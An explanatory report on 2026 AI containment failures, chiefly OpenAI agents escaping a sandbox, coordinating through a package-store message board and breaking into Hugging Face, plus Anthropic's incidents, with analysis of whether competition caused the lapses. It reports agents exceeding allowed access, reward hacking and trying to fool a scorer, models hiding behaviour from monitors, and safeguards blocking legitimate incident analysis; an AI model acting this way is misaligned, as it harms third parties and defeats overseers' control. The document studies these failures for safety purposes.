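# Containment of AI systems and whether competitive pressure explains safety lapses

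## What containment means and what the race explanation claims

Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what an AI system can reach, change or use. A company might run a new model on machines with no internet connection, keep its own passwords away from the model, and have an employee watch what the model does. In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers reported that AI systems had acted outside such limits. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported three break-ins, later adding a fourth, from January. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an overview from China's state news agency, reported that by early August Meta had confirmed a similar case and the UK AI Security Institute,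 a government testing body, had catalogued 19 actions that went beyond the rules of its own cybersecurity tests.

Many observers blamed competition for safety lapses. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. This explanation implies that the companies would have taken more care if they had been racing less, which could be false even if they described every reported incident accurately.

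### Agents, sandboxes and tests without safeguards

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. While a chatbot asked about trains to Edinburgh would describe the timetable, an agent would open the railway's website, compare fares, fill in the form and, if the payment page failed, look for another way to buy the ticket. People want agents to be this persistent, but persistence also makes them hard to contain, because an agent may try to get around a deliberate barrier much as it would a broken payment page.

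A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which software restricts a model's access to other systems. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those inside nuclear power plants, where operators often "air gap" a system, meaning that they physically cut it off from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was not air-gapped, because the models in it could connect to a service for downloading software.

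In a safeguards-off evaluation, testers remove some or all of a model's usual refusals and filters to measure what it can do. If a model refuses to attack a practice target, testers learn little about whether it could have succeeded, and developers want to know that before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this reason for such tests and states that they are safe only if the test environment contains the model. The models in the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July ran without the filters and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, but still had their safety training.

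Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. It happens because developers train models partly by trial and error, using software that scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, even if the model exploited a loophole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild case. In February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after staff saw it writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In a case closer to ordinary cheating, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

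### Boxing an AI

People were writing about how to lock up a powerful AI before any system needed it. They called this boxing or confinement; the broader term, capability control, also covers off-switches and other limits on what a system can do. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that within some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. Others looked for designs that might still work. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and Roman Yampolskiy published a study of how to stop a confined system from leaking. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom, a philosopher, compared capability control with what he called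 motivation selection, which works on the system's goals and which most researchers now discuss as alignment. In Bostrom's view, capability control can only supplement alignment, because a more capable system will be better at finding the flaws in whatever confines it.

The incidents of 2026 were simpler than these thought experiments. In Anthropic's July cases, a wrong setting had left the internet connection open, so no model had to outwit a guard, and the models got into outside systems by basic means such as weak passwords. But the older literature's point that a box makes the system inside it less useful still applies. An agent with no internet access cannot buy the train ticket. Checking the containment also takes staff and time. Competition could give developers a reason to skimp on containment only because it has these drawbacks.

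### What the system did and what people left undone

A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operator intended. A safety lapse occurs when people or an organisation do not take a precaution they could have taken, whether or not harm follows. Either can occur without the other, but news reports tend to treat them as the same thing because lapses are usually discovered after a containment failure.

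Lapses that cause no failure are probably common. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have many times not put internal safeguards in place. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude broke into somebody's real systems, or about one run in 23,500. The review was incomplete, so the fourth incident came to light only later. Anthropic also conceded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If that was a lapse, it presumably affected a great many of those runs but led to a break-in in very few. Anyone who studies only the break-ins will miss most of the lapses, and lapses are what competition would have to influence.

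Failures without lapses are harder to find. The escape of OpenAI's models would be one if the only problem were the flaw that let them out, because nobody had known of it. An OpenAI employee told Booth, on condition of anonymity, that the company patches the escapes it finds but cannot patch everything "a creative AI can do". However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports from OpenAI's own technical account that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI already expected, based on expert assessments and test results, that the best models could carry out such an attack.

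The UK institute's tests are a less clear case. Its staff deliberately gave the models open internet access and switched off some filters to see the most the models could do. Whether this was a lapse depends on what else the staff could reasonably have done. In hindsight, some precaution would have prevented almost any failure, so "could have taken" should be judged by what people knew at the time and what they would have had to give up to take the precaution.

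### The race explanation

Competitive pressure is the gain a developer expects from moving faster relative to its rivals, or the loss it expects from moving slower. It is a matter of expectation, so a company can feel it while comfortably ahead. The race explanation is the claim that a safety lapse would have been less likely had there been less of this pressure. In symbols, with L for the lapse and C for the level of competitive pressure:

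P(L | C set lower) < P(L | C as it was)

The two cases being compared differ only in C and whatever depends on it. The claim is about likelihood, so it can be true even if the lapse had other causes or might have happened without C.

The race explanation also depends on what "less competition" means. It could mean fewer companies, one company with a long lead, or the same companies under an agreement that slows them all. A firm with no rivals might still cut corners to please its investors, while a firm bound by an agreement could stop for a month to check its sandboxes without losing ground. Most people who blamed the race in 2026 had something like the agreement in mind. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to help develop the means to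 slow AI development across the field, arguing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do.

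The signatories made a claim about speed, and did not write that the race had caused anyone to leave out a precaution. Some commentators went further. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the nonprofit AI Policy Network, read the letter as saying that the pressure pushes companies to release products "faster than they know how to control". Neither named a check that a particular team skipped because of a particular rival. The race explanation also deserves some caution because it suits the companies, moving the blame from a firm's decisions to its situation. The writer Cal Newport instead considers OpenAI's sloppiness the real issue in the Hugging Face case. The two explanations are compatible, since people in a hurry are often sloppy, but they differ on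 whether OpenAI would have been just as sloppy without competitors.

### Three looser claims

The race explanation attributes safety lapses to competition between AI companies, which is different from attributing them to the companies' wish for money. A monopolist would also want money, and that wish can encourage care as well as haste, because customers do not like breaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the two in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the passage that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei grants that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits, but predicts that the intensity of the race will still make it harder to focus on the risks of autonomous AI. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". He may well be right,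 but a commercial motive for publicising an incident does not explain why the incident happened.

Another related claim is that AI progress is fast. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that computer security will take years to catch up with what models can do, so more escapes are likely unless developers deliberately slow down. This could be true even if there were only one developer. Competition may set the pace, but that needs evidence. In Anthropic's account of its own spring, for example, the company was producing training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than its systems could vet them, and reward hacks and wrong settings piled up faster than staff could fix them. The account does not mention a rival as the reason for the speed.

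The newsletter author thezvi holds that the labs are "all massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety work, and that spending more would benefit each lab on purely selfish grounds. Together, these views count against the race explanation. If a company could improve safety without falling behind its competitors, its failure to do so is a mistake, and relieving competitive pressure would not obviously correct it. The race explanation requires that at least some precautions set a developer back, or that its managers believe they would.

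### From competition to a break-in

Rivalry between companies explains an incident involving a third party's server only if competition changes what developers choose to do, those choices weaken precautions, and the weakened precautions let through a failure that stronger ones would have stopped. The first two steps make up the race explanation, and the third connects it to the incidents. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 51 per cent confident of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Good evidence for one step does not support the others.

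The last step has the best support so far. Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented its July incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every internet path before a test began and watching the logs in real time. It also stated that the safeguards on its publicly released models would have blocked the behaviour. The company was also fairly open about the middle step. In April it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its choice about where to focus left a weak spot, but it hardly looks like the choice of a company thinking only of speed.

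Evidence on whether competition drove such choices is thinner and mixed. A press report summarised by OODA Loop, based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, links OpenAI's increasingly aggressive training methods to its race with Anthropic over cybersecurity skills. Some of those people said OpenAI had received warnings that its approach could end in a breakaway hack. But Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month in the spring, despite facing the same competition, and Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training.

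Competition could also lead to break-ins without any safety lapse. If rivalry makes models more capable sooner, a sandbox that was good enough in January may not hold in July, even if nobody has become less careful. The race would then have helped cause the failure, but the race explanation would not apply, because it concerns lapses. Telling these routes apart requires records of who knew what and when, and some understanding of what the precautions are and how each works.

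## How AI systems are kept within bounds

Developers usually surround a model with several precautions so that if one fails, another may still hold. Security engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, applies the idea throughout a model's life, with sandboxes during research, monitoring while employees use the model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. The incidents of 2026 happened at the research stage, where containment depends on how developers isolate the model's code, restrict its network, hand out passwords, word its instructions, monitor its actions and decide when to stop it.

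These precautions differ greatly in how much they slow development. A developer in a hurry has much more reason to skip one that delays research for weeks than one that only requires adding a sentence to a prompt.

### Isolating the code and the network

Isolated execution means running a model's programs inside a sandbox, which should keep a destructive program from damaging anything outside it. Developers often use containers, which start quickly but share the core of the host machine's operating system. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and shares less with its host, so it is usually harder to escape but uses more computing resources. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says it now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk code.

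Stronger isolation takes a lot of engineering. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to frontier research, with many workloads for its upcoming model Astra on hold until engineers had moved them to the new environment. Isolation usually fails because of a flaw in the isolating software, and virtual machines have flaws too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models escaped from hardened virtual machines when it set them to attack its own defences.

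Network limits determine which other computers a program can contact. They protect outsiders even if the model has taken over its sandbox, and they keep it from downloading the answers to its test. Cutting every connection would block the many tasks that need a software package or a web page, so OpenAI's sandboxes fetched packages from an internal store, and some could read web pages through a controlled cache. A model can get out through a shared service like these if the service can reach the internet, as the package store could in July. OpenAI is now limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations and barring high-risk work from both direct and indirect internet access.

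Wrong settings are a more ordinary cause of failure. The open connection in Anthropic's July cases was one example. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found several more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None of these compromised systems outside the sandbox.

In October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). In *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) explains that frontier models need to practise finding information, operating websites and using software, and that training without such tasks would not reflect the work they do later. To preserve some of this practice, OpenAI stored and indexed a large collection of web pages in advance for the models to search and browse. The models presumably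 still can't practise tasks that need a live website, such as buying a train ticket.

### Passwords and instructions

Credentials are the passwords and keys that people and programs use to prove their identity, and permissions determine what the holder may do. Restricting them limits the damage after an escape, because a model that reaches a customer database without a key still cannot read it. During security work in the spring, Anthropic let fewer human and automated accounts keep standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

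Using a separate key for each task creates more work, because staff who used to have permanent access must ask for it, and somebody has to issue and track the keys. A shared key avoids this work. OpenAI had given its research sandboxes a shared key to the package store, and agents used it to leave each other messages there without having to hack anything. A developer also can't control the keys that other people leave exposed. The models that broke into Hugging Face used keys they had found on the public internet.

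Scope instructions specify which systems a model may touch and what it may do to them. They can change a model's behaviour a great deal, though they do not physically block anything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall below 1 per cent of its usual level when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the sparse prompts typical of research tests. Because the software changed along with the instructions, the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Instructions are still easy to add. Their main drawback may be that a model told firmly to stay within bounds becomes too cautious for testers to see everything it can do.

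Instructions fail when a model loses track of them, misinterprets them or prioritizes finishing the task over following them. OpenAI found that long-running models were worse at retaining instructions. Anthropic attributed its July incidents partly to recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test.

### Monitoring a run and stopping it

A real-time monitor checks what a model is doing during a run. Anthropic's monitor for cybersecurity tests looks for determined attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor first uses detectors that need little compute to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). These pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need more compute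 and examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored (the computing a model does to produce its output). The chips used for monitoring could otherwise run experiments, so a developer might cut back on monitoring to keep up with a rival.

Monitors often fail because they aren't running where they are needed. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its internal coding agents and largest training runs. It now estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had already studied the attack. But if it is roughly right,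 the main weakness was limited coverage, which a company can fix by spending more.

A model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training for this reason. It also tries not to score models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to conceal what they are doing, but in the spring it found that some training runs had scored the reasoning by accident.

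An alert is of little use unless the person who receives it can stop the run. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network, traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. Under the company's new rule, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This reverses the previous default, which was to continue when in doubt. OpenAI is also writing down who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

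OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up the activity, so by its own targets a run could continue for an hour, a long time for software, before anyone stopped it. The company is therefore developing tools that halt whole classes of tests at once and end a test automatically if nobody answers. Stopping tests quickly will sometimes interrupt expensive work unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms, a team with a deadline may start looking for reasons to dismiss the next one. Competition could therefore weaken containment even if nobody removes a safeguard, because the wording "expected to pause" leaves room for argument.

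### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asked all of them to commit to these practices and adopted them for its own tests. Anthropic believes cybersecurity tests need special care because they encourage persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because testers repeat them many thousands of times.

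Under these practices, a cybersecurity test has no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service are kept outside the sandbox. The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

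The tester also has the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because a thousand more attempts may reveal a weakness that one attempt missed.

Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution. If the practice target is offline, an agent that has learned to persist will look for another way to complete the task, and that way may lead outside the test. According to OpenAI's records, in May the company unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that the agent could not reach. The agent responded by trying to break into the package store.

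Every prompt must name the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as instructions. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, but the description of the environment becomes false. A model that has been told it has no access and then reaches a real website may conclude that the website is part of the simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models reasoned this way in the July incidents.

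During the run, the tester gives a monitor the same description of the task's limits. If the model crosses them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. The scheme's weak point is that it depends on commitments from Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic did not describe how it would verify that partners keep them.

Most of these steps take little time or money. Checking a connection, trying out a task and rewriting a sentence would not put a developer months behind a rival, so competition is a rather weak excuse for skipping them. It is at least a believable excuse for skipping long escape tests and constant monitoring, which need more staff and computing.

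### What a second layer is worth

Suppose a tester does 10,000 runs with one layer of containment that fails once in 1,000 runs. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance of no failures is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The tester then adds a second layer of the same quality, so a model can get out only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.001 × 0.001 of the runs, or one in a million. The expected number of escapes across the series falls from 10 to 0.01, and the chance of any escape is about 1 per cent.

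This gain depends on independence. Let s be the share of each layer's failures that come from a common cause, one that disables both layers together. Then, for a single run:

P(both fail) = s × 0.001 + ((1 − s) × 0.001)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10 |

If only one failure in a hundred has a cause common to both layers, escapes are 11 times as frequent as they would be if the layers failed independently. If every failure has a common cause, the second layer adds nothing. Adding more layers with the same weakness would barely help.

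Anthropic's four incidents had a common cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in tests built by the same partner, in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The wrong setting removed the network limit and also made the prompt false, which weakened the model's own reasons for holding back. Phrasing the limit as an instruction makes the prompt less dependent on the network setting, which is probably a better reason to write limits this way than good style.

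The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 runs are independent. In practice a tester may use one set-up for all of them. If that set-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the average is still 10 exposed runs, but either all 10,000 are exposed or, far more likely, none are. Checking the seal can then prevent thousands of failures at once. Runs can also affect each other. At OpenAI the agents shared working techniques through their messages, so one agent's discovery became available to the others.

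OpenAI is trying to make the layers of containment in its research environment more independent. High-risk workloads get one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the wider computing cluster, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary. The company is also isolating or replacing shared services that could let a workload bypass both sets. It assumes that a model may take over any one workload, service or machine, including through a previously unknown flaw. That seems sensible after July, although two layers built and configured by the same team may still share that team's mistakes.

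### Why limits need rechecking

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to one model in one sandbox. A better model may find a hole in the same sandbox that its predecessor missed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's newest models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. A tester whose containment record came from the earlier model would have had little reason to rely on that record for the newer ones.

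Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had already stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's escape test keeps up with new models automatically, because the model that attacks the sandbox is the one the sandbox will have to contain. OpenAI is automating similar attacks with its own models so that it can repeat them regularly.

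OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as a goal and doubts that AI developers can yet make such arguments as rigorous as those industries do.

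Present safeguards may offer only limited support for such an argument. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals or habits their developers did not intend, was unlikely, partly because the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities and partly because safeguards would probably limit the damage. The research group METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

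The review was fairly light. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR states, however, that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. A risk that is low because AI systems have limited abilities will not stay low as those abilities grow.

### Whether containment is possible in principle

Some computer scientists doubt that any amount of checking would be enough to contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the brightest people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that no general method of containing one can exist. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this problem is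 undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

The argument uses a strict definition of containment, under which a controller must stop a program whenever it would harm humans and let it run otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines whether program R will do harm when given input D. If this procedure existed, we could apply it to a new program that first runs a program T on input I and then carries out a harmful action. The new program would reach the harmful action if and only if T stops, so Harm would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such procedure can exist.

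The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It excludes a perfect judge of all programs, but allows for a cautious one that sometimes blocks harmless programs. A controller that blocked everything would contain any program perfectly, but would make it useless. The proof also leaves open the possibility of settling particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They noted that about 40 programs with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no general method for such programs can exist.

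A practical sandbox also differs from the controller in the proof because an engineer can remove the network connection without predicting whether the model would misuse it. The proof itself assumes that T is cut off from the outside world in this way and so cannot hurt anyone while it runs. A time limit avoids the halting problem too, since running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour.

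Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove useful properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people run billions of programs every day without any guarantee of absolute safety. They answer that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which must take in information about the whole world and act on it if it is to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a serious objection to confining such a system permanently, but it has little bearing on whether a tester in 2026 could have kept a cybersecurity exercise off the internet, which required a correct setting and someone to check it.

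## How OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI used to measure how good they were at attacking computers. In each of the test's 898 tasks, a model has to exploit one weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, though customers get it with filters against hacking.

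The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI staff had already seen signs of trouble in late May. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what the agents did.

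### Early signs in May

The trouble started in training, when an agent tried to break into the package store on 8 May because its spreadsheet task was impossible. It failed to reach the internet but left a file in the store. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its own task left a note there asking other agents to upload the file. Agents that found such notes the next day began to add their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone.

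By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the store contact the internet for them, partly by using information on the board. That day, agents in an unrelated project found six Hugging Face users' keys exposed online and used them to create content on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the Hugging Face break-in in July, more than six weeks later.

Around the same time, an internal team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what the team did next. The company concedes that weaknesses in how staff passed early warnings to people with the authority to act contributed to the incident.

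The delay probably affected the model as well as the sandbox. The research model was in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents more often probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, also rose sharply. If the team's observation had reached the people running the training, they could have repaired the environment before the model learned more from it.

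### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a monitoring tool raised the alert about scanning inside the research network, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. It is unclear how much they knew at the time. OpenAI writes that the staff linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other machines. Their advice is hard to defend if they understood all this on the day. But almost any alarm during a hacking test is easy to explain away, and if OpenAI worked out part of this later, the staff may have seen only the kind of traffic they would expect from such a test.

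The agents carried on for another week. On 4 July their traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. Staff who investigated on 5 July found an unauthorised user account, along with programs and settings that the agents had added. They took the store offline the same day, cancelled the agents' keys and began blocking the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. A rebuilt store was running about five and a half hours after staff opened a security incident.

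Rebuilding the store also erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. They appear to have treated the episode as a software flaw. But another team at the company, and possibly the staff on call on 27 June, had evidence of a tendency in the model that rebuilding the store would not fix.

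OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding the compromise. Its researchers started several large ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had enough budget to run for days. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. OpenAI's records show agents reaching an outside website roughly three hours later, at 00:06. Within a day, the agents had a new message board.

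A more cautious restart would not have taken much extra time or effort. The agents got out so quickly that watching a small batch closely for a day might have shown that the repairs were not enough. But a small batch might also have missed the problem, because the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys online and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents used keys like these, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, to start running their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. In all they ran commands on 41 production servers, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

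Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and published its account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days later. The company first detected the attack through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real threats from harmless signals. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

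Hugging Face also had weaknesses to fix. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards improved its alerts so that a severe one would page somebody within minutes on any day. At the time of the disclosure, it did not know who the attacker was or which model the attacker had used. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts the timeline that the company later published, which covers about 17,600 actions and puts the agents inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days.

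On 17 July, while its ExploitGym runs were still going, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store's credentials. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The flagged activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover what the agents had done elsewhere if they had left its own infrastructure alone.

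OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. So OpenAI could stop a model over a smaller breach once the right people recognised it as a breach. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, exactly four weeks after the on-call staff had advised against stopping the run. On 29 July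 it found and shut down another version from the same family.

The public account took weeks to settle. OpenAI (2026) first described the model mainly responsible as a "pre-release model", then added a week later that it was an internal prototype the company had never intended to release. Hugging Face released details sooner. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own statement.

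### Why the models did it

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that the specified weakness is useless for 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets.

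An agent with an impossible task can still score by cheating, and the research model had learned in training that cheating can earn a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing set-up, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI says it patches the vast majority of the reward hacks it observes, but this one had strengthened the tendency to cheat before anyone caught it.

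OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness.

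The agents were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's August summary still calls the search for solutions a primary driver.

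The agents' persistence made matters worse. OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, to see the most the models could do. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board, perhaps partly because a longer run gives an agent more time to find it. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, or for asking for clarification.

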